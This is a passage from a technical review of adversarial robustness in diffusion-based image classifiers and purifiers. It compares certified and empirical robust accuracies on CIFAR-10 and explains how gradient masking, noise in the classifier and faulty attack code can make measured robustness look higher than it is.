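This takes only one extra network evaluation and acts like an average over many runs of the first version. With 100 noise levels, it reached a certified accuracy of 80.7% at a radius of 0.25 and 50.8% at 0.75, against 77.4% and 35.7% for the exact version. Cleaning each copy with diffusion purification and then classifying it with the plain diffusion classifier gave 68.8% and 41.2% at the same radii.

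The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate is valid even though the classifier's probabilities are approximate. A poor approximation would make the votes less unanimous and shorten the certified radii.

### Ceilings on attack success

The best results came from the approximate version with 1,000 noise levels, on 512 test pictures with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Clean accuracy was 91.2%, and certified accuracy was 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. Since certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, it also sets an upper limit on the attack success rate:

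attack success rate ≤ 1 − certified accuracy / clean accuracy.

This only works if both figures come from the same smoothed classifier at the same noise level. Chen and colleagues tried σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a table of best results could easily combine the clean accuracy of one classifier with the certified accuracy of another. Here the clean accuracy is 91.2% for each of the first three radii, then drops to 77.3% at a radius of 1.0, where 38.2% is certified. This pattern fits the limit on the radius, since σ = 0.25 can certify only up to 0.80 with 10,000 votes. The first three figures can therefore share that noise level, while the fourth needs more noise. The percentages also convert to whole numbers of images out of 512.

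| L2 budget | Correct without attack | Certified | Highest possible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 467 | 421 | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 467 | 362 | 22.5% |
| 0.75 | 467 | 279 | 40.3% |

So no attack on this classifier with a budget of 0.25 can succeed on more than about 10% of the pictures it labels correctly, or on more than about 22% at 0.5. Because the sample is small, the second figure could be about four points higher or lower over the whole test set. The confidence limits add very little uncertainty. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of false certificates among the 467 is at most about 0.5.

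The upper bounds on attack success allow a rate of zero but don't make it likely. An uncertified image may have an adversarial example within the budget, or the proof may be too weak to rule one out. At a budget of 0.5, the certificate is compatible with a measured success rate of 1%, and also with a true rate of 20% if the attack missed most of the adversarial examples.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

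The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. With σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.25 requires only that about 84% of the copies get the correct label, so a single run on one noisy copy could be wrong about 16% of the time with no attacker present. At the edge of the radius, the proof guarantees only that the correct label keeps more than half of the votes, so a single run could be wrong nearly half the time. An attacker who queries a one-vote version will see many wrong labels and might count them as successes, but these errors don't contradict the proof.

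Even 10,000 votes may not be enough to determine the winning class when the top two are close. The usual prediction procedure therefore runs a statistical test on the vote and abstains if the lead is too small. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) also follows this procedure. Anyone evaluating such a classifier has to specify whether an abstention counts as an error.

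The certificate also doesn't extend to the plain diffusion classifier or to the Robust Diffusion Classifier with its likelihood maximisation. Chen and colleagues believe the plain classifier is the more robust one, because it can use lightly noised pictures for accuracy and heavily noised ones for protection, and they recommend it for practical use. This is an intuition, and the only proof for the plain classifier is the slope bound, which covers only tiny radii. The plain classifier's 76.95% robust accuracy under attack and the 70.7% certified at the same budget belong to different classifiers, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy.

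One smoothed prediction with 10,000 noisy copies of a picture, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels takes 100 million network evaluations. (Chen and colleagues give a billion, which doesn't match their own settings.) An attack that needs 10,000 predictions would take a trillion evaluations per picture. Published attacks will therefore nearly always target versions that need less computation, and those versions have no useful certificate.

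### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work does not appear to outperform the noised diffusion classifier at small radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues also clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier votes. The cleaned copies are sometimes badly distorted, so the team searched for the noise that distorts them most and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with 10,000 votes each. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* chooses the noise level separately for each picture and uses a second round of voting to certify that choice too.

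| Method | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised diffusion classifier (2024) | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Training on the worst distortions (2025) | 75.2% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Noise level chosen per picture (2025) | 70.5% | 57.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% |

At 0.75 the first two are level, and at 1.0 Hedayatnia and colleagues are ahead, with 46.6% against 38.2%. Their upper bounds on attack success are lower even at small budgets, at 7.4% for 0.25 and 16.5% for 0.5, because their classifier gets fewer images right to begin with and those tend to be easy. The noised diffusion classifier is still the better choice at 0.25 and 0.5 for anyone who wants correct answers under attack.

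The strongest recent certificates that involve no voting come from *LipNeXt* (2026), a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. This limits how fast the output can change, so one ordinary run gives both the label and the certified radius. The largest version tested on CIFAR-10 has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, and its certified accuracies are 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so at 0.5 it is at most 55.8%, well below the noised diffusion classifier's 70.7%. At 0.25 it is probably about 72%, ten points below the diffusion classifier. However, LipNeXt's guarantee carries no probability of error from voting, and it applies to the same network an attacker would face,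 which is deterministic and takes little compute to run.

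## Do gradient-based attacks fail because the classifier is robust?

No useful proof of robustness covers the diffusion classifiers that people attack in practice. The case for their robustness therefore rests on failed attacks, most of which follow gradients. A gradient-based attack fails when no adversarial example exists within the L2 budget, but it also fails when misleading gradients keep it from finding one. Researchers have often mistaken this second kind of failure for robustness.

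### Following the gradient

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x). With an L2 budget of ε, each step computes

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · g / ‖g‖₂), where g is the gradient of L at x_i.

Dividing g by its length makes every step α long, however small the gradient is. Proj scales the total change back if it exceeds ε.

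The attack's settings can matter as much as the classifier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-attacked thirteen published defences and weakened all of them, although almost all had already been tested against attacks designed for them. One defence, a group of networks trained to differ from each other, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack on CIFAR-10. Its gradients were usable, but the original attack had stopped too early. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, raising the number of steps from 10 to 250 cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. A different gradient attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and works back towards the original, then cut it to 0%.

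AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. One version raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other aims at particular wrong labels. The third attack, FAB, looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square, is a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients. AutoAttack protects against badly chosen step sizes, but three of its four attacks still need useful gradients.

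### Three ways to lose the gradient

A defence masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence's design can cause this, and a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. k-Winners-Take-All, for instance, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values survive, so the output jumps, and a gradient computed at one point says little about the next. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defence cleans the picture with a function g before a classifier f labels it. The attacker runs f(g(x)) as usual, but computes the gradient as if g had returned its input unchanged:

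∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned picture g(x).

This works if the cleaned picture closely follows the input. No single step is quite right, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers. The gradient for one draw may point in a different direction from the gradient for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation or EOT, averages over n independent draws r₁ to rₙ before each step:

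∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x).

This multiplies the cost of the attack by n.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. The gradient is then a product with one factor per stage, so if each stage halves it, twenty stages shrink it by a factor of about a million. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating the defence's loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

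They then examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference of 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. PixelDefend, one of the seven, used a generative model to shift each picture towards more probable ones before an ordinary network labelled it. Under attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%. The likelihood maximisation in the Robust Diffusion Classifier is a newer version of the same idea.

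The plain diffusion classifier has only some of these problems. Its gradients vary because it draws random noise. But it evaluates the network separately at each noise level and adds up the errors, so there is no long chain. The five steps of likelihood maximisation do form a chain.

### The same labels without a gradient

A likelihood-based classifier can also lose its gradient through the scale of its scores alone. The softmax turns the errors e_k of a diffusion classifier into probabilities p_k, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

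∇L = Σ_k p_k (∇e_y − ∇e_k).

Each wrong label contributes a useful direction that raises the correct label's error relative to the wrong label's error. But the gradient formula multiplies that direction by the wrong label's probability. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, every wrong label has a probability near zero and the gradient nearly disappears.

The invented cat picture from earlier has total errors of 20 for cat, 21 for dog and 24 for frog. Multiplying all errors by the same positive constant never changes which one is smallest, so every possible picture keeps its label, but the multiplication severely affects the gradient.

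| Errors multiplied by | Gap between cat and dog | Probability of dog | Stored in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 200 | 200 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 |

PGD still works in the second row because it rescales each step to the same length. In the third row, the probability is below about 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive number in single precision, the usual format for neural networks. The computer therefore stores it as zero, so the gradient is also zero. PGD stays at its starting point, and the picture is counted as robust, even though this classifier has exactly the same adversarial examples as the one in the first row.

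The attack can start to fail well before that. Once the gap reaches about 17, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient loses the part that raises the cat error. The remaining part lowers the dog error. Since the errors under different labels tend to rise and fall together, this may lower the cat error just as much, so the attack makes no progress.

A diffusion classifier can easily produce gaps this large because it adds up squared errors over 3,072 pixel values and as many as 1,000 noise levels. Whether the softmax saturates therefore depends on whether the programmer divides by those numbers. The attacker can get around saturation by dropping the softmax and increasing e_cat − e_dog directly. One of AutoAttack's loss functions is a ratio of score differences, so a common factor cancels, but this helps only if the attack receives the scores rather than the softmax probabilities.

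Tramèr and colleagues found a saturated softmax in a defence that mapped each picture to a point and chose the nearest of ten fixed target points, one per class. Its largest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. A standard attack on CIFAR-10 left 24% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, let the same attack reduce accuracy to 18%. An attack on the distances themselves reduced it to below 0.5%. Rescaling was therefore not enough, and to be fully effective the attack needed a loss that matched the rule the classifier used to choose a label.

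### Generative classifiers that failed

Earlier generative classifiers give limited support to the common argument that small perturbations should not mislead diffusion classifiers because generative models learn what whole pictures look like.

Early results for generative classifiers were promising. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues built a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, with a separate generative model for each digit. It chose the digit whose model best explained the image, and it withstood attacks much better than ordinary networks did. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) introduced deep Bayes classifiers and reported that they were more robust than discriminative networks, including on CIFAR-10.

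A deep Bayes classifier also tries every label in turn. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a network encodes the picture under each label into ten random codes. One decoder rebuilds the picture from a code, and another predicts the label. Each label's score combines the reconstruction error, the label prediction error and two terms for how probable the code is. For CIFAR-10, the classifier's input is features from an ordinary pretrained network rather than raw pixels.

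In the original evaluation, accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every MNIST pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. This suggested that the attack was failing. Tramèr and colleagues then compared the four terms of the score and found that only the error of the label guess differed much between classes. They aimed PGD at that term and averaged over 100 codes instead of ten, which is a form of EOT. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets, under L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An even simpler attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time by making the pretrained network's features match those of a picture from another class.

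On MNIST, the adversarial examples worked in only 90% of runs, even with a good attack. The classifier mislabelled unmodified digits 5% to 10% of the time because of its random codes. Fixing the random seed did not affect the classifier's accuracy, but it let the attack succeed on every picture, so randomness had accounted for all of the remaining robustness.

This break is not direct evidence against diffusion classifiers. The term that decided the label came from a discriminative decoder trained to predict labels. The reconstruction error, which is all a diffusion classifier uses, had almost no effect on the label. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would also work on the MNIST classifier of Schott and colleagues.

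A closer relative of the diffusion classifier did fail. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) applied Bayes' theorem to the probabilities from a score-based model, which is a diffusion model in a different mathematical form. The resulting classifier, SBGC, was as accurate as good discriminative networks on CIFAR-10 but remained vulnerable to adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues later measured 95.04% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under both an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. SBGC computes a picture's probability by following it along a single path to pure noise, whereas a diffusion classifier averages its errors over fresh noise at every level.

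Averaging over fresh noise is not sufficient either. Chen and colleagues also trained a multi-head diffusion network that averages in this way, but they used the cross-entropy loss, so it learned to tell labels apart instead of predicting noise. It labelled 82.48% of test pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. It could also no longer generate pictures, and its output looked like noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that denoising forces a network to rely on features that survive perturbation, and that the cross-entropy loss does not. SBGC, which learned to denoise but does not average over fresh noise, also had a robust accuracy of 0%. It is therefore plausible that a diffusion classifier needs both, although the two systems differ in other ways as well.

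### What the attacks found at a budget of 0.5

Chen and colleagues' test on 512 images used AutoAttack and also covered other classifiers. JEM in the table is an older generative classifier that treats an ordinary network's scores as joint probabilities of images and labels. The adversarially trained network was trained on L2 adversarial examples, the same type used in this test.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Attack success rate |
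|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.04% | 0.00% | 100% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 26.37% | 71.6% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 76.95% | 17.7% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 82.03% | 8.7% |
| L2 adversarial training | 95.90% | 84.77% | 11.6% |

The adversarially trained network has the highest robust accuracy, but the Robust Diffusion Classifier has the lowest attack success rate. The rankings differ because the classifiers mislabel different numbers of pictures before any attack. The Robust Diffusion Classifier starts with 460 correct labels and loses 40, while the adversarially trained network starts with 491 and loses 57. The 31 extra pictures are probably close to the boundary between two classes, where an attack can easily change the label. If a classifier already mislabels them, fewer of its correct labels are easy to change.

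Users care about the total number of errors, whatever their cause. After the attack, the Robust Diffusion Classifier misclassifies 92 of the 512 pictures and the adversarially trained network misclassifies 78. With so few pictures, neither this difference nor the difference in success rates is large enough to rule out chance. The diffusion classifiers' advantage over JEM and SBGC is far too large to be due to chance.

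The adversarially trained network also does badly against attacks it did not train on. Its robust accuracy drops to 53.32% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 75.67% for the Robust Diffusion Classifier. On StAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values, the network scores only 5.08%, while the plain diffusion classifier scores 93.55%, exactly its clean accuracy. The diffusion classifier may be very robust to StAdv, or the attack may not have worked on it at all, and we can't tell which from this number alone.

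### The case against masking

Chen and colleagues argue that their classifiers do not mask gradients, and they have a good case for the plain diffusion classifier. It is fully differentiable, so AutoAttack can use its true gradients. These clearly work, because at the much looser L∞ budget of 8/255 the attack succeeds on about 62% of correctly labelled pictures and robust accuracy falls to 35.94%. They also measured the average size of the gradient, which was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ per pixel value, within the range of four adversarially trained networks. A saturated softmax would have produced a far smaller gradient. A few pictures could still have no gradient, but the average makes general saturation unlikely.

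The gradients also vary little from run to run. The gradient was computed ten times for each of 100 pictures, and the directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The diffusion classifier scored about 0.98. This fits the design, since each prediction averages over noise at every level. So the 76.95% is probably a reasonable estimate for the plain classifier, though only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

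The evidence for the Robust Diffusion Classifier is weaker, because AutoAttack cannot easily differentiate through its likelihood maximisation stage. So by default the attack used BPDA, treating this stage as if it returned its input unchanged. Chen and colleagues checked in several ways whether this approximation was good enough, all at the L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Steps of likelihood maximisation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
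|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA | 69.92% |
| 1 | Exact gradients | 69.53% |
| 5 | BPDA | 75.67% |
| 5 | Lagrange attack | 77.54% |

With a single step of likelihood maximisation, exact gradients fooled the classifier on two more pictures out of 512 than BPDA did, and Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA is sufficient. Their strongest evidence is that this step raises robust accuracy from 36% to almost 70% even when the attack has exact gradients. But the step draws a random noise level and a random noise image, so its exact gradient is also random, and they do not mention averaging over several draws in this comparison. An exact gradient for one unlucky draw may be no better than a smooth approximation.

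They never attacked the five-step version, the one they recommend, with exact gradients, because the computation needed too much memory. The approximation error can build up from step to step, so agreement after one step doesn't guarantee agreement after five. This is a concern because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA becomes much less effective against diffusion-based purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean pictures. BPDA works well on simple filters and JPEG compression because their output is close to their input. Likelihood maximisation may weaken BPDA less than those purifiers do because it can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, although even this lets it move a picture further than the L2 attacker can.

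The Lagrange attack searches for images that the classifier mislabels but to which the diffusion model assigns high likelihood, because likelihood maximisation should change such images very little. Athalye and colleagues got around an optimisation loop in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tried three weights for the likelihood term, including zero, and counted a success if any of them worked. Robust accuracy was still 77.54%, slightly higher than under plain BPDA. They interpreted this as a sign of robustness, but an attack that finds fewer adversarial examples than a simpler one adds no information about the examples that both might have missed.

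A further attack, following Tramèr and colleagues, altered each picture to try to make its scores match those of a picture from another class. Accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, marginally above the clean accuracy of 89.85%, so the attack had no measurable effect. Plain BPDA, however, fooled the same classifier on dozens of pictures. Matching scores is also hard on adversarially trained networks, which are robust, so this failure isn't evidence of masking.

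Gradient similarity is also a limited test for this version. BPDA leaves likelihood maximisation out of the gradient, so the similarity measures only how closely the approximate gradients agree with each other. They could agree almost perfectly and still all miss the direction in which the full classifier is weakest.

### How much of the gain comes from randomness

Chen and colleagues tested two forms of likelihood maximisation that pursue the same goal on average. The slower form averages the denoising error over all noise levels at every step, while the faster one draws a single random level. In front of an ordinary network, without a diffusion classifier, the slower form had a robust accuracy of 2.34% at the L∞ budget and 12.5% at an L2 budget of 0.5. The faster form's robust accuracy was much higher, at 71.68% and 75.00% respectively.

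With a diffusion classifier behind it, the effect at the L2 budget is smaller but still visible.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelihood maximisation | 93.55% | 76.95% | 17.7% |
| Average over all noise levels | 93.16% | 80.27% | 13.8% |
| One random level per step | 88.18% | 84.76% | 3.9% |
| One random level, multi-head network | 89.85% | 82.03% | 8.7% |

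The random draws account for more of the improvement than likelihood maximisation does alone. They also lower the attack success rate to 3.9%, although robust accuracy only equals that of the adversarially trained network. The success rate is again low partly because clean accuracy is lower.

Chen and colleagues credit the randomness and argue that it makes the classifier truly more robust, because averaging over random draws smooths out the small peaks in the loss where adversarial examples lie. This is possible in principle, since randomised smoothing obtains proven robustness from noise in a similar way. Alternatively, a single random draw may make BPDA's gradients too erratic to follow. The 2.34% result shows that BPDA is effective against likelihood maximisation once the random level is gone, so approximating the stage as an identity can't explain the whole difference. But the result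 doesn't settle whether randomness removed the adversarial examples or hid them from the attack.

The Robust Diffusion Classifier paper offers two pieces of evidence that randomness did not hide the gradients from the attack. The first is a repeat of the attack on that classifier using EOT with 1, 5 and 10 draws, which gave a robust accuracy of 68.75% each time. This test used only 64 images and the L∞ budget, but the unchanged result is informative, since if random gradients were a serious problem, ten draws should usually have made the attack stronger. The second is the paper's statement that it accounted for randomness with 100 draws, but those draws were used to measure gradient similarity, not to run an attack. By that measurement, gradients are far more random when likelihood maximisation is placed in front of an ordinary network than they are for the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The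 EOT test on the Robust Diffusion Classifier is therefore weak evidence about the jump from 2.34% to 71.68%.

A more direct test would fix the random draws for each image and then attack the resulting deterministic classifier with exact gradients. If robust accuracy stayed near 82% at the L2 budget, randomness could not account for much of the measured robustness. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

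### Re-tests by other groups

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published an independent adaptive attack on the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Later papers include its results, which can give the impression that several groups have confirmed them. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a clean accuracy of 89.85% and robust accuracies of 75.67% and 82.03%, all identical to the original figures. The same 75.67% appears in one of its tables under AutoAttack and in another under BPDA with EOT. Zhang, Chen and colleagues almost certainly copied the figures, which is normal for comparisons but provides no new evidence.

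CausalDiff tries to separate the features of an image that determine its label from the rest. Its clean accuracy is 90.23% and its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 is 86.33%, so the attack succeeds on only 4.3% of the images it classifies correctly. The defence first applies likelihood maximisation and then runs a second optimisation to find the features, so an attacker has to differentiate through two loops instead of one. Given what has happened to earlier defences with such loops, the result needs confirmation from outside the group that proposed CausalDiff.

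Sometimes the attack did not use the diffusion classifier's gradients. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports strong robustness to white-box attacks for a classifier built from Stable Diffusion. With an L2 budget of 0.05, a tenth of the usual one, robust accuracy was 81.18% for the plain version and 86.05% after further training on adversarial examples. But the attack's adversarial examples were generated against a ResNet50, an ordinary network, so for the diffusion classifier this was a transfer attack. The results show that perturbations made for the ResNet50 often fail on the diffusion classifier, but they don't measure its robustness to attacks designed for it.

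One of the classifiers that Yagoda and colleagues built on diffusion features was much less robust when re-tested with a proper attack. It had 81% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 33% under APGD alone, which is inconsistent because AutoAttack includes APGD. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report that a simple evaluation with EOT reduced the 46% to 17.3%. If clean accuracy stayed at 81%, the attack success rate rose from 43% to 79%.

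Huang and colleagues also trained a similar classifier on diffusion features and fixed the noise during the attack, so that randomness could not help. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but much less well than an adversarially trained one. The features therefore had some real robustness, but the random noise had made it look greater than it was.

This result doesn't apply directly to diffusion classifiers. EOT should change the plain diffusion classifier's results much less, because that classifier sums over many draws of noise, while a feature-based classifier uses only one.

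RobustBench excludes random defences and those that optimise each input, so it is little help in comparing these systems. According to Huang and colleagues, its competitive models all rely on adversarial training. For an L2 budget of 0.5, the 84.77% robust accuracy in Chen and colleagues' comparison is a good guide to what such networks had reached by 2024. The network with that score was trained on images from a diffusion model, a method they describe as state of the art on robustness benchmarks. They also note that most of the comparison models score about the same on their 512 images as elsewhere. Newer entries may have scored higher. Much of the recent work on adversarial training concentrates on the L∞ budget, and a network that Huang and colleagues trained for that budget in 2026 keeps 69.19% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5.

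## How much did randomness inflate the measured robustness of purification?

Outside groups have attacked diffusion purification far more often than diffusion classifiers, so its record helps show how well early robustness figures withstand later attacks. Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, the best-known purifier, in 2022 and reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget of 8/255. Later attacks cut this to about 45%. At the L2 budget of 0.5, the same attacks reduced accuracy much less.

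### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first adds noise to the input, up to a chosen step t* of the forward process. Against L∞ attacks the usual choice is step 100 of 1,000, where the picture has a weight of 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32. Against L2 attacks it is step 75. The diffusion model then removes the noise one step at a time:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ẑ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t · (fresh noise),

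where α_t is 1 − β_t and σ_t sets how much new noise each step adds. Finally, an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned picture.

Purification is meant to hide the perturbation under noise and then restore the original picture through the reverse process. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that it instead increased the average L2 distance between adversarial examples and the clean pictures from 1.08 to 3.64. It replaces a small harmful change with a larger, mostly harmless one, most of which comes from the random draws. When Liu and Wei varied the noise and the input separately, the noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

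Gradients through this design take a lot of memory and computation. The standard method keeps the internal values of every network evaluation in memory, and DiffPure evaluates its network 100 times in a row. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. The gradients also vary widely from run to run. By the measure Chen and colleagues used, they are more than 640 times as random as those of the diffusion classifier, so an attacker has to average over many draws, each of which needs a pass through the whole chain.

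### Better gradients

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and stores almost nothing. This gradient is exact in theory, but *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice the solver's small numerical errors accumulate and make the gradient inaccurate.

Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shorter "surrogate" process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Using 200 steps of PGD, with gradients averaged over 20 noise draws per step, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy at the L∞ budget to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the adjoint method. AutoAttack, usually the more reliable attack, left 63.60%, and BPDA left 81.45%. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with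 averaged gradients for evaluating purifiers.

Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores only the image at each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. The table shows results for DiffPure with the same type of large classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Noise up to step | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
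|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 100 (L∞), 75 (L2) | 71.29% | 80.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | 100 (L∞), 75 (L2) | 51.13% | 82.97% |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact | 100 | 44.53% | 72.65% |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact | 125 | 40.62% | 75.59% |

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, reports a similar L∞ figure of 45.83% for DiffPure under its own attack.

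Chen and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% under L∞ and from 80.60% to 75.59% under L2. The two final figures come from different noise levels. With noise up to step 100, the level used for the L∞ figure, the L2 figure is 72.65%, a fall of eight points instead of five. Neither L2 figure uses DiffPure's usual noise level for L2 attacks, so the noise level may account for some of the fall. At step 100 clean accuracy was 90.97%, which gives an attack success rate of about 51% under L∞ and 20% under L2.

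Lee and Kim's attack lowered measured robustness by 20 points under L∞ but not under L2, where their figure is two points higher than the original. That gap means little because the groups tested different random samples of images. Even Chen and colleagues' robustness figures are probably too high, because they averaged over only ten draws per attack step. By their own measurement, it would take about 640 to make DiffPure's gradients as steady as a diffusion classifier's.

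### Mistakes in the attack code

"Exact" gradients are exact only if the code that computes them is correct. In *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu listed five faults in how earlier attacks computed gradients through purifiers. They measured the effect of each, mostly on a single CIFAR-10 image.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few noise draws | The averaged gradient is still mostly noise | It keeps improving up to about 64 draws, while earlier attacks used 10 to 20 |
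| Rounded time steps | The backward pass evaluates the network at slightly different times from the forward pass | At DiffPure's usual setting, the error is as large as the gradient itself |
| Randomness not replayed | The backward pass recomputes the steps under slightly different conditions | Below 0.01% for DiffPure, but possibly serious for other designs |
| Missing guidance gradients | Some purifiers compare each step with the input, and the gradient omits this path | The error can exceed 10,000 times the correct gradient |
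| Mismatched surrogate | The code applies gradients for large steps to pictures from small steps | The error is about as large as the gradient |

They found the last fault in *DiffHammer*'s code. They only suspect the rounding fault in several earlier attacks, because those probably used the same software library.

To isolate the effect of the gradients, Kassis and colleagues first kept the usual test, which purifies the final adversarial example once. Their corrected attack left DiffPure with 48.05% robust accuracy at the L∞ budget, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study by Yiming Liu and colleagues that also used full gradients. But Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with the same type of classifier and an approximate gradient. The 62.11% was therefore an outlier, and the corrected attack didn't set a new low, although it took only ten steps and Lee and Kim's took 200. Several groups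 using different methods have now measured 45% to 50% on this test. Their agreement suggests that their code is correct, but it is weaker evidence about DiffPure's robustness, since all of these attacks average gradients over random draws and could miss the same adversarial examples.

### What counts as a success?

A perturbation has some probability p of fooling a randomized classifier on each run, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. They can run the classifier once on the final picture. They can also run it N times and count the attack as a success if any run is wrong, which suits cases where an attacker can keep submitting the same picture, such as to a face-recognition login or a spam filter. Or they can let the defender take a majority vote over several runs and count the attack as a success only if the vote is wrong.

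The attack's chance of success depends strongly on the rule for combining runs. If the runs are independent and each is wrong with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N under the any-of-N rule. Under a majority vote of 11 runs, it is the chance that at least six are wrong.

| One run | Any of 10 runs | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | below 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 8% |
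| 60% | above 99.9% | 75% |

Papers can therefore report the same perturbation, with a 30% chance of causing an error, as a moderate success, a near-certain success or a near-certain failure.

Some clean pictures also fail the any-of-N test. Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure ten times on each of 512 unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures. It was right in 90.98% of all runs, but only 76.56% of the pictures got the correct label all ten times, so the test would count more than a fifth of them as successful attacks without any attack. If every picture had the same 9% chance of error in each run, about 61% would have failed at least once. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a minority of unstable pictures, which are also the easiest to attack.

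Wang and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues both make the any-of-N rule even harsher by testing new copies at every step of the attack. With 100 steps and ten copies per step, a picture must be classified correctly in up to 1,000 runs, and a single error counts as a success for the attacker. If the chance of error were a constant 0.1% per run, the attack would succeed about 63% of the time. The perturbation changes between steps, so the runs don't all test the same adversarial example, but "any of 10" still understates how many chances the attacker gets.

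Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure under several of these rules, using AutoAttack with corrected gradients at the L∞ budget on 256 pictures.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 10, tested at every step | 89.06% (one run) | 17.19% |
| Any of 20, tested at the end | 89.06% (one run) | 35.16% |
| Majority of 10 | 91.02% | 39.45% |
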